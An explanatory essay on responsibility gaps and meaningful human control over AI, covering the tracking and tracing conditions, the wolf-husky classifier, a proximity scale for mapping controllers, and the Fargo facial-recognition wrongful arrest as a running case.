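# The Tracking Condition: Mapping Who Controls an AI System and Making Their Roles Visible

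## Why is it hard to say who is responsible for what an AI system does?

Some philosophers hold that an AI system, together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works, must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans. They call this requirement the tracking condition, and the whole combination a socio-technical system. The condition is part of a wider effort to deal with responsibility gaps, where an AI system contributes to an outcome and no human can fairly be held responsible for it, in some sense of "responsible". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that meeting the condition requires mapping the people and organisations that design, control, regulate and use a system, and being open about the role each of them plays. A recent arrest in the United States shows the kind of problem that prompts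 such proposals.

In the spring of 2025, several bank frauds took place in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition system that searches billions of pictures from the internet. The search turned up Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police shared the lead with Fargo detectives, who sent a report to the county prosecutor. A judge signed a warrant on July 1, and officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps two weeks later. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes and the charges were dropped (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, CNN).

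Everyone involved could point to someone else. In Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, defended the process by citing its "checks and balances", in which a prosecutor had received the evidence and a judge had issued the warrant. A week later he apologised, though not to Lipps. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), he explained that detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had sent in the surveillance photographs as well as the picture on the fake ID. The West Fargo department replied that it had shared the lead at Fargo's request and had never had enough evidence to charge anyone itself. Fargo police told CNN they could not determine whether Lipps had spent months in a Tennessee jail because of a probation matter or a fight over extradition.

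Some of these excuses are weaker than others. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota, a routine step in police work. In September 2026 she sued for $10 million. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) lists the defendants as the city of Fargo and the detective who requested the warrant, whom she does not accuse of using the software himself. The city has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). A court may still find the detective or the city at fault, but that would do little to settle whether the company that supplied the match, the department that bought the system, or the officials who let the warrant through were also responsible.

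### Matthias's dilemma

The philosophical debate began with the worry that sometimes everyone involved has a valid excuse. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the familiar principle that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts. Ordinary machines fit this principle well enough. The manufacturer hands control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

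Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to pick its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to do so. The programmer can answer that the algorithm was suitable and contained no mistake, since the vehicle chose its route using data it collected after landing. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its software uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries out actions and adjusts to the results. Learning this way involves making mistakes, so the maker of such a system cannot remove them all without also removing its ability to adapt.

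The argument can take the following form:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has sufficient knowledge of it and control over it.
2. Machines that learn in use sometimes act in ways that no maker or operator could predict or control.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias concluded that this leaves society with a dilemma. It can stop using such machines, which Matthias did not think realistic, or keep using them and face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

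The first premise has wide support, and the second is plausible for the examples given. But the conclusion covers only the particular action, such as the hole on Mars or the half hour on the 34th floor. An engineer who could not foresee that error may still have known that errors of that kind would occur. Matthias concedes in a footnote that an elevator company might be responsible for selling the product without proper warning, but sets this aside as a different point. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give it much more weight, arguing that a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system, or a car company manager who knowingly puts one on the road, can be culpable for that decision. The dilemma is therefore strongest where nobody knowingly made such a decision, or where so many people took part that it was no single person's decision. Others reply that these gaps in responsibility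 are not new, or that society can live with them.

### Four kinds of gap

"Responsible" is ambiguous, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, philosophers at Delft and Radboud universities, think this has hampered much of the debate. They distinguish four senses of the word and find a different gap in responsibility for each.

Matthias was writing about culpability, which is blameworthiness for wrongdoing and depends on intention, knowledge or control. The standard example is an automated car crash that was avoidable in principle but that no individual could have predicted or prevented. One cause is that the car's performance may change from moment to moment as its software takes in new data, which makes it unpredictable. The resulting problems are practical as well as moral. People who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and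 the public may turn its anger on a scapegoat.

Suppose a patient asks her doctor why the diagnosis is cancer. The doctor has relied on a deep learning system, trained on known cases, and even its designers don't clearly understand how it tells positive from negative. Perhaps nobody has done anything wrong, but the doctor can no longer explain the reasons for the decision, as people normally expect of one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the duty to give such reasons moral accountability. Opacity causes this gap. Some of that opacity is technical, but developers also keep their systems closed to guard against industrial espionage and keep customers.

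Officials owe more formal explanations. The two philosophers borrow Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Their example comes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not give the reasons for failures in the digital systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. The cause is that much of caseworkers' discretion over individual claims has passed to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data. Many of them work at outside firms, and citizens rarely see their work. In Fargo, police chief Zibolski could not explain to the public how West Fargo's system was run. He told reporters that his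 department would stop using its matches because "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen", as Sottile reported.

An active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong, when people don't know about or can't carry out their duty to prevent harm and promote goals that society shares. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that any damage to users' privacy or political freedom is not her concern. Her education and business culture never taught her that she had such a duty. Other people know their duty but can't carry it out. Soldiers may understand the laws of war and still use a new AI weapon illegally because they lack training or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

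These gaps affect one another. An engineer who expects to be asked for reasons is more likely to think about consequences beforehand, so a loss of accountability can lead to a loss of active responsibility. It remains unclear how common any of this is. The 2021 paper uses conceptual analysis and examples, and it leaves it to later research to determine which gaps emerge with which systems.

### Many hands, and software that does not learn

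One cause of several of the gaps is the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contribute a little to an outcome. The problem is much older than AI. Scholars of government and large organisations described it decades ago in their work on bureaucracies.

Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters an old address for a family on benefits, and a second agency copies the record, trusting it because it is official. A programmer, following instructions, has written a rule that flags any mismatch of addresses as possible fraud. A manager who is short of staff and needs to save money has dropped the manual check of flagged cases. The payments stop and the family falls behind on the rent. No single contribution seems bad enough to deserve blame for an eviction, and the family may never find out which office to complain to. This difficulty arises even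 though the software does not learn and any programmer could read its one-line rule.

This is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the view that learning machines created the responsibility gap. Matthias's own paper offers them some support. Before describing a Mars vehicle that learns, Matthias describes one that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible for that accident either, and society bears the loss. The operator loses control because of distance and bad visibility, with no machine learning involved.

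AI increases the number of people involved and makes their work harder to see. For a single automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list a driver, a carmaker, a company that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, and the many other drivers whose trips provide data. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. Legal rules that depend on individual fault suit a clear and serious failing by one person much better than a long series of small failings. The Fargo arrest is closer to this kind of case. The match was wrong, but the complaints are about what people did with it afterwards, and none of them depends on software that changed its own behaviour.

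### From autonomous weapons to meaningful human control

The question entered politics through autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. If such a weapon kills civilians by mistake, it may be difficult or impossible to hold any soldier morally or legally responsible. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, argued that international law should contain a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". Later that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the organisation asked diplomats in Geneva at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful.

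The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than any agreement on what it meant. UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, observed that many people had dropped the words "over individual attacks", so they might mean control over the whole weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. This vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, and it is still used. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged states in November 2026 to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The same month, a UN arms conference fell short of a treaty mandate because of US and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

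One simple reading was that a human must be "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. Critics found this too weak early on. Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues in more detail that a person in the loop may be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may also lack the information or options to do anything useful, lack the psychological capacity to respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. Blaming her anyway would be unfair, and criminal courts, which usually look for knowledge, intention and opportunity, might well refuse to convict.

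In the Fargo arrest, at least a detective, a prosecutor and a judge were in the loop between the computer's match and the jail, and any of them could have stopped the process. Their presence did not amount to meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined as control strong enough to ground moral responsibility. They gave it two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons, as described at the outset. Tracing requires at least one human in the chain to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

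### The 2021 proposal

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci took up this theory as a way of dealing with all four gaps together. Better explanations of how the software reaches its outputs would not be enough, they argued, because the gaps also have organisational and political causes. Tracking calls for a systematic account of the control roles, which are the positions from which an actor's reasons can change what the system does, whether by steering it, designing it, funding it or regulating it. (An "actor" here is always a person or an organisation, never a piece of software.)

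The analyst first maps all the relevant actors in the system's design, control, regulation and use, records each actor's reasons, intentions and values, and asks how far the system's behaviour reflects them. Institutions must also make the control roles visible by showing who decided to build, permit or use the system, and for what purpose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this organisational and political transparency. They illustrate it with a fatal crash of an Uber test car. The legal process settled on the operator in the vehicle, but their approach also considers the company that chose to test on public roads and the Arizona authorities that gave it the opportunity.

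A map of the Fargo arrest would likewise extend beyond the detective to Clearview AI, whoever bought its product for West Fargo, the prosecutor and the judge. It would also have to record that, according to Sottile, Fargo's police executives did not know West Fargo had bought the system, and the county had no easy way to tell Fargo detectives when someone arrested on their warrant was in custody. Explaining the face-matching algorithm would not have revealed either fact. But it is unclear whether anyone would have drawn such a map in time, since the executives did not know the system was there.

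Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect the map to extend the search for culpability and accountability after a harm to actors whom a narrow idea of control leaves out. They also expect it to help designers, managers and policy-makers recognise their own duties and notice conflicts between values before a harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present this as a sketch for others to develop. The analysis is to cover the extent to which the actors' reasons "are (or should be)" reflected in what the system does, a phrase that leaves much open because it combines a factual question with a moral and political one. An investigator can try to establish whose reasons shape the system, and may get it wrong, but investigation alone can't settle whose reasons should shape it.

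## What does it mean for a system to track human reasons?

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for a system to track a person's reasons, its behaviour must depend on them, so that if the reasons had been different, the behaviour would have been different too. This rules out a system that does what someone wanted by luck. They drew the idea from a theory of moral responsibility and a theory of knowledge, neither of which was about machines. It is one of several accounts of meaningful human control.

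### Guidance control

The theory of responsibility comes from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if ordinary causes determined those actions in advance. Earlier compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought a person was responsible for an action if it came from her own desires and character and nobody forced her. But someone with a serious mental disorder may also act from her own desires without being responsible for what she does. Recent compatibilists therefore require a capacity for rational control.

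Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it over an action if the process in her mind that led to the action meets two conditions:

1. The process is moderately responsive to reasons. Given a strong reason to act or not to act, the person can recognise it and act accordingly in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances.
2. The process is the person's own. She has taken responsibility for it, in that she sees, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them.

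Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street whom she could rescue without serious risk, know that she ought to help, and still stay indoors. She recognises the reason, but the process that produces her behaviour doesn't respond to it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond well to reasons, but through a process that isn't really her own. A process can be someone's own without being sensible. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random, and she is still responsible for it.

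Because the requirement covers a range of circumstances, the test includes situations that never arose. Fischer and Ravizza use these situations to describe a disposition of the process that actually operated, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. They do not claim that the person could have brought those situations about.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory was about a single person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by drawing on philosophers who argue that human thinking includes tools and surroundings as well as the brain. If that is right, a weapon and the people who command it can together form the process that leads to an attack, and we can ask whether the whole process responds to reasons. On this view, handing part of a decision to a machine doesn't automatically remove human responsibility, because responsibility never depended on a power that only humans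 have. Someone who thinks that nobody is ever morally responsible, because everything people do has prior causes, will not accept the theory's starting point.

### Nozick's conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make "responsive" more precise by drawing on Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan watches Federer come close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final. She goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off the television, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play while she was in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The fan was right and had good grounds for her belief, but she didn't know that Federer was the champion.

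According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The fan fails the third condition. If Nadal had recovered after the rain and won, she would still have believed that Federer was the champion.

The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were a certain way. They are stronger than the "if ... then" of elementary logic, which counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. In elementary logic, "if Federer lost, the fan believes he lost" is true simply because Federer didn't lose. Whether the subjunctive version is true depends on what the fan would have believed if Federer had lost.

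The same test applies to instruments. Suppose an officer uses targeting software to find out whether there are children at a target. The software tracks the presence of children if it would report them when they were there and not when they weren't. A thermometer tracks a room's temperature in this sense.

### A classifier that detected snow

Software can give many correct answers without passing this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main illustration is a program that labels animals in photographs as wolves or huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained it for an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), using 20 photographs chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the program labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

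There are four kinds of photograph to consider:

| Photograph | This program's label | Label from a program that tracked wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf with snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky without snow | Husky | Husky |
| Husky with snow | Wolf | Husky |
| Wolf without snow | Husky | Wolf |

The training photographs were all of the kinds in the top two rows. A program that detects snow and a program that detects wolves give the same labels there, so no amount of accuracy on such photographs would tell them apart. To track wolves, the program would have to meet these conditions in a great variety of settings:

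- If the animal were a wolf, the program would label it a wolf.
- If the animal were not a wolf, the program would not label it a wolf.

The program fails to meet the first condition because it can mistake a wolf on grass for a husky, and the second because it can mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrongly describe it as classifying new pictures "unfailingly". Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice, and it made both kinds of error. They showed ten of its results, including one error of each kind, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw an explanation of each result, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.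 The sample was small, but the results suggest that even trained people can miss a failure of tracking when most of the answers are right.

Two other examples in the 2018 paper are historically doubtful. One is that a British naval defence system in the Falklands War mistook an incoming Argentine missile, a French-made Exocet, for a friendly one. The best-known ship lost to an Exocet in that war was HMS Sheffield, and a defence minister called allegations of such a mistake "without foundation" in a reply recorded in Hansard (1983), the official record of the British Parliament. A minister's denial is weak evidence by itself, but the navy's own inquiry attributed the loss to other causes, including the crew's failure to act on a warning from another ship and the lack of a close-range defence system.

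In the other story, the military trained a neural network to recognise tanks, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992, found that they contradicted one another, and could not find an original source. The story may have started with a remark by the computer scientist Ed Fredkin. In an email quoted in the online post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled suggesting from the audience at a talk, decades earlier, that the weather explained a network's success with two pictures of a field. The husky experiment is therefore the best of the three examples, though a classifier that researchers made badly on purpose can't show how often real systems have this fault.

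### Facts and moral reasons

A weapon that reliably detected children would still not be under meaningful human control if it fired at them regardless. The system has to track the relevant facts, and it also has to track the moral reasons of the relevant people and put them into effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires it to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. One can write this double demand as another pair of conditionals:

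- If the world were different in a morally relevant way, the system would register the difference.
- If the relevant people's moral reasons were different, the system would behave differently to match.

Suppose a commander would hold back from an attack because there are children at the target. If the people there were instead young men carrying explosives, she might have good reason to attack, and the system would have to adapt. Here her reasons change because the facts do, but they can also change while the facts stay the same, for instance if her superiors forbid all attacks near a certain hospital. A weapon that nobody could update with the new order would fail to track that reason, however good its sensors were.

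The words "demonstrably and verifiably" add a requirement to the conditionals. Even if a weapon responded correctly in every situation, it would not be under meaningful human control by this definition until someone could show that it did.

Taken strictly, the conditionals would exclude almost any software that works with probabilities, since it will sometimes be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by allowing people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for a particular purpose. A robot that helps patients, for example, should arguably respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a commercial setting. They don't propose a number, and a single number would probably not be enough. A program could avoid missing any wolves by labelling every photograph "wolf", or avoid false alarms by labelling every photograph "husky", so a threshold needs one limit for misses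 and another for false alarms. With the targeting software, failing to report children who are present is much worse than reporting children who aren't, so the limit on misses should be much stricter.

Whether a device tracks the facts can also depend on who is using it. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 percent more fuel than is in the tank. A crew that knows about the error can correct for it, but the gauge will mislead a new crew that hasn't been told.

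### The machine need not understand values

The gauge shows why the condition applies to the whole socio-technical system. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, nobody has to program abstract values into the machine, because the humans in the system can apply them. A weapon does not need to understand why children matter, provided that people who do understand can affect what it does in time.

The process that led to Angela Lipps's arrest in the Fargo case could have worked this way. A face-matching program can't find out whether a suspect was in North Dakota on the day of a fraud, but detectives could have checked. The process as a whole tracks that fact only if it would not jail a suspect who was somewhere else at the time. It jailed Lipps even though she was elsewhere, so the people and the software together failed to track a fact that presumably mattered to all the officials involved.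 A single case can't show how often such a process fails, which one would need to know to apply a threshold.

Changing the surroundings can also help. Suppose an automated car can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers could try to improve the car, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a city could instead provide separate lanes for automated and ordinary vehicles. The conditionals then have to hold in fewer situations, because the car no longer meets cyclists. The lane and the people who maintain it become part of the system, since the car is still as dangerous as before to a cyclist who gets in through a gap in the fence.

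Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that machines working without supervision can track human reasons on present-day battlefields, where many morally relevant features are too hard for them to interpret. They have the same doubt about learning systems that can reprogram themselves, because nobody may be able to show that such a system still tracks the reasons of its designers or regulators.

A person can therefore also be in control without being close to the action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda disagrees, arguing that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, will use the weapon only where it can act on their intentions, and that they are clearly to blame if they use it elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control is possible at a distance,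 but they doubt that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons, because a commander may follow the rules without understanding what the weapon can do.

The definition requires the reasons to be human, but it doesn't specify whose they are. They can be close to a single action, such as "brake now", or more distant, such as plans and values. An automated car should obey traffic laws and perhaps some unwritten conventions of the road, even when its passenger would prefer otherwise. People who agree that tracking is necessary may still disagree about whether a given car does it, because they disagree about which norms it should follow.

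Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, breaks tracking down into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against one another, and choosing an action on that basis. A car, for example, has to take account of both its passenger's wish to be home in time for a football match and her wish to arrive safely. Kozlovski objects that even when everyone agrees on the reasons, they may not favour any one option once weighed. Suppose a company uses software to choose between two applicants, one more experienced and the other more original, and the company's reasons don't make either the better choice. If the software recommends the experienced applicant, it hasn't gone against anyone's reasons, but those reasons don't explain why it chose her. One could require only that the software stay within the options the reasons permit, but something other than human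 reasons would then settle the choice, perhaps in the same way every time.

### The commander with an unlawful weapon

Tracking doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander whose autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of armed conflict. She knows this but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, and gains the military advantage she wanted. They conclude that the system meets the tracking condition, because although the weapon doesn't respond to some important moral reasons, it responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield she wants it to respond to. The tracing condition is also met, and there is no gap in responsibility because the commander is clearly culpable. In their view, meaningful human control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

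This conclusion is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same paper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that the military robots of the time could not track the reasoning international law requires, such as whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. They conclude that such a robot would be outside meaningful human control if it decided to attack unsupervised in an unstructured environment. But the unlawful commander's weapon fails to track this legal reasoning in much the same way.

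Perhaps the difference lies in the commanders, because the weapon can follow the reasons of one who doesn't care about the law but not those of one who intends to obey it. This makes some sense if the aim is to find someone responsible, but it oddly implies that a commander could bring a weapon under meaningful human control by lowering her own standards. It also strains the phrase "relevant moral reasons", since the wish to gain an advantage by an unlawful attack is hardly a moral reason. The verdict on this case depends on whether tracking concerns the reasons people actually have or the reasons they ought to have, which philosophers dispute.

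### Tracing

A system could respond to reasons very well and still leave nobody in a position to answer for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this with the tracing condition, their version of Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own. It starts from cases like that of a drunk driver. She may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person.

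With complex technology, one person often makes the earlier choice and another causes the later harm. Modern aircraft have a system that can steer them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to it in an emergency. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision he can no longer prevent. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, the responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

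The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who meets both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects, given her role.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's later version requires such a person for each relevant action of the system and adds that she must be able to fulfill her role.

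The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The programmers of a weapon might know its limits very well but not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders might accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. In that case, no one meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is arguably a responsibility gap, even though nobody means any harm.

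A rule that makes the commander responsible would not close the gap. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would need to consider before launching an autonomous drone, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. An official procedure doesn't give a general the ability to judge these things in practice. The condition therefore calls for training, and for research into what people can realistically do in their roles.

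A system can also meet the tracing condition without tracking anyone's reasons properly. Suppose the manager of a nature park installs the husky classifier to warn hikers about wolves, knowing that it only detects snow and that people will blame her if it fails. In summer it misses every wolf. Responsibility traces back to her because she chose to rely on the classifier, but it was never under meaningful human control because it didn't track her reason for installing it.

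It is less clear how much the manager or the general must understand. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough, or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He notes that the theory is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different kinds of system. The phrase "in a position to understand" is also open to interpretation. A commander who skipped a course on the weapon's limits was arguably in a position to understand them, while one whose army offered no course was not. If so, even when both commanders make the same mistake with the same weapon, whether there is a responsibility gap may depend on the training their army provided.

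## Who belongs on the map of actors, and how is it drawn?

An actor belongs on the map if their reasons can change what the system does, or if the system affects them. For most AI systems this includes many people, some of whom influence the system's behaviour much more directly than others. A driver who brakes and a parliament that passes a speed limit both influence how fast a car goes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio devised the proximity scale to put such influences in order.

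### The proximity scale

The scale builds on a model from traffic psychology. In 1985, John Michon divided driving into three tasks: planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the controls. Each task limits the one below it. A driver's plan to go home limits which turns she makes, and each turn limits how she moves the wheel.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this was too weak as an account of control over automated cars. A person might count as in control simply because the car follows her general plan to go home, even if she has no idea how it drives. Software that steers would also count as having a kind of control, although nobody can hold software responsible. Michon's model is also mostly about a single driver, but many other people affect how an automated car behaves.

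They therefore turned to the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman had distinguished intentions about what to do now from intentions about the future, which are usually part of larger plans and help people coordinate with one another. Alfred Mele called these "proximal" and "distal" intentions. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can be reasons for action too, because they also coordinate people's more immediate intentions.

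Suppose a driver turns right to leave the motorway. She is going home because she wants an early night, and she wants an early night because she hopes to do well at work the next day. All of these reasons can explain the turn. The proximity scale orders them by how closely they influence what the car does, which depends on time and complexity. "Turn right" comes just before the movement and doesn't break down into simpler reasons. "Go home" comes earlier and includes many turns and changes of speed.

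Different actors typically hold reasons at different points on the scale:

- Closest to the action are reasons such as "brake" or "steer right", which a driver or remote operator holds.
- Further away are plans such as "drive home", which a driver or passenger may hold without having any view about the individual turns.
- Furthest away are laws, social norms and general values such as road safety, which governments and whole societies hold.

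Only the order of reasons on the scale matters, and an analyst can divide the scale into as many regions as are useful. When someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, "steer away from that crater" is still the closest reason to what the vehicle does, despite the long delay.

Time and complexity usually go together, but not always. A regulator that orders every car of a certain model off the road tonight has a simple and immediate reason, although regulators normally belong at the far end of the scale. The scale therefore sorts reasons better than actors, and one actor may need several entries. Distance on the scale also doesn't measure strength, since a rule that engineers built into the software years ago may constrain a car more firmly than anything the driver does. Whether the more distant reason should prevail in a conflict is a separate question.

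### Companies and states as controllers

Most of these actors never touch the controls, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio still count them as potential controllers because their reasons can influence the system through other people and things. A bus passenger gets to work as planned without choosing the bus's speed. A city that wants slower traffic near a school can influence an automated car through a road sign, a law, or the map in the car's software. In this sense a company, a society or a state can control a system, and several of them can do so at once.

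It is less clear what it means for a company to have a reason. The sales staff may want a car that rarely interrupts the driver, while the safety engineers want frequent warnings. Philosophers disagree about how groups can have intentions, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio set that debate aside. It may be enough for a map to record the reasons the company acts on, inferred from its budgets, contracts and instructions to staff. Departments that want different things can have separate entries.

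The tracing condition requires a human being, so a company can't satisfy it by itself. An organisation's entry on the map should therefore include the job title of someone who answers for the organisation's role in controlling the system.

### What to record

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci left the details of the map to later work. One way to draw it is to give each actor a row and record the following:

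1. **Role.** The actor may design, control, regulate or use the system, or do several of these. Some people are only affected by it.
2. **Reasons.** These are the considerations the actor really acts on, from the most proximal to the most distal.
3. **Value.** This is what the actor is meant to serve, which may be different. A software company that is meant to serve patients' safety may act mainly to win its next contract.
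4. **Channel.** The actor's reasons may reach the system's behaviour through code, a default setting, a contract, a rule or the training of staff.
5. **Test.** The analyst supposes that the actor's reason is different, holds the rest fixed, and finds out whether the system would behave differently.
6. **Ability and authority.** Ability includes the knowledge, time and tools to influence the system, while authority is permission to do so. An intruder who breaks into the software has ability but no authority.

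The test applies the conditionals behind tracking to one actor at a time. Sometimes an analyst can run it directly, by changing a setting and putting last month's cases through the software again. She can't do this with more distant actors, such as a parliament, so she may have to look at what happened when a rule changed in the past, or ask the people who would carry out a new rule what they would do. This evidence is weaker, and she should mark on the map which kind she used.

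When the analyst holds the rest fixed, she should fix the other actors' own reasons but let those actors respond to the change. A regulator, for example, influences medical software by getting the company to alter it. If the analyst assumes that the company would go on doing what it does now, the regulator will seem to have no influence.

Changing one reason at a time can also miss influence that two actors share. Suppose a head of department and her staff all want to deal with urgent cases first. If she stopped caring about urgency, the staff would carry on, and if they stopped caring, she would order them to continue. In each test, the reason would appear to make no difference. The analyst would have to change the head's and the staff's reasons together to see its effect.

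It can be difficult to tell what caused a change in a system's behaviour, even when the change is obvious. In *No One to Blame* (2026), a data science team leader describes how hard it is to know whether an algorithm learned a behaviour by itself or the organisation intervened. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar problem with system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's request. Each company in a chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the model then starts treating a group of people unfairly, a company can't tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's, or a combination. It could test the effect of removing its own instructions, but it can't do this with instructions it has never seen.

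### An invented hospital tool

Suppose a hospital buys software that examines chest X-rays and moves those that may show lung cancer to the front of the radiologists' queue. This example, including everything in this table, is invented.

| Actor and role | Reason | Value to serve | Channel | If the reason changed | Ability and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist (use) | "Look at this one next" | The right diagnosis for each patient | She can reorder the queue | The order would change at once | Full authority, but four minutes for each X-ray |
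| Head of radiology (control) | See likely cancers within a day | Prompt treatment | Default threshold for a flag; staff training | The software would flag more or fewer X-rays | Can change the threshold, but has no figures on missed cancers |
| Hospital management (control) | Shorten the queue without hiring | Good care within the budget | Contract; staffing | Radiologists would have more or less time for checks | Can cancel the contract, but knows little about the software |
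| Software company (design) | Match the diagnoses in old records | Accuracy | Code and training data | A new version would rank X-rays differently | Can retrain the software, but can't see how staff use it |
| Supplier of the underlying image model (design) | Keep one model for all customers | Reliability | Model updates | Rankings might change after an update | Can update without asking the hospital |
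| Ethics committee (control) | Patients too ill to leave their beds should not wait longer | Fairness | None | Nothing would change | Can advise, but can't require a test |
| Medical regulator (regulation) | Restrict the software to adults | Safety | Conditions of approval | The company would admit children's X-rays | Can withdraw approval, but relies on the company's data |
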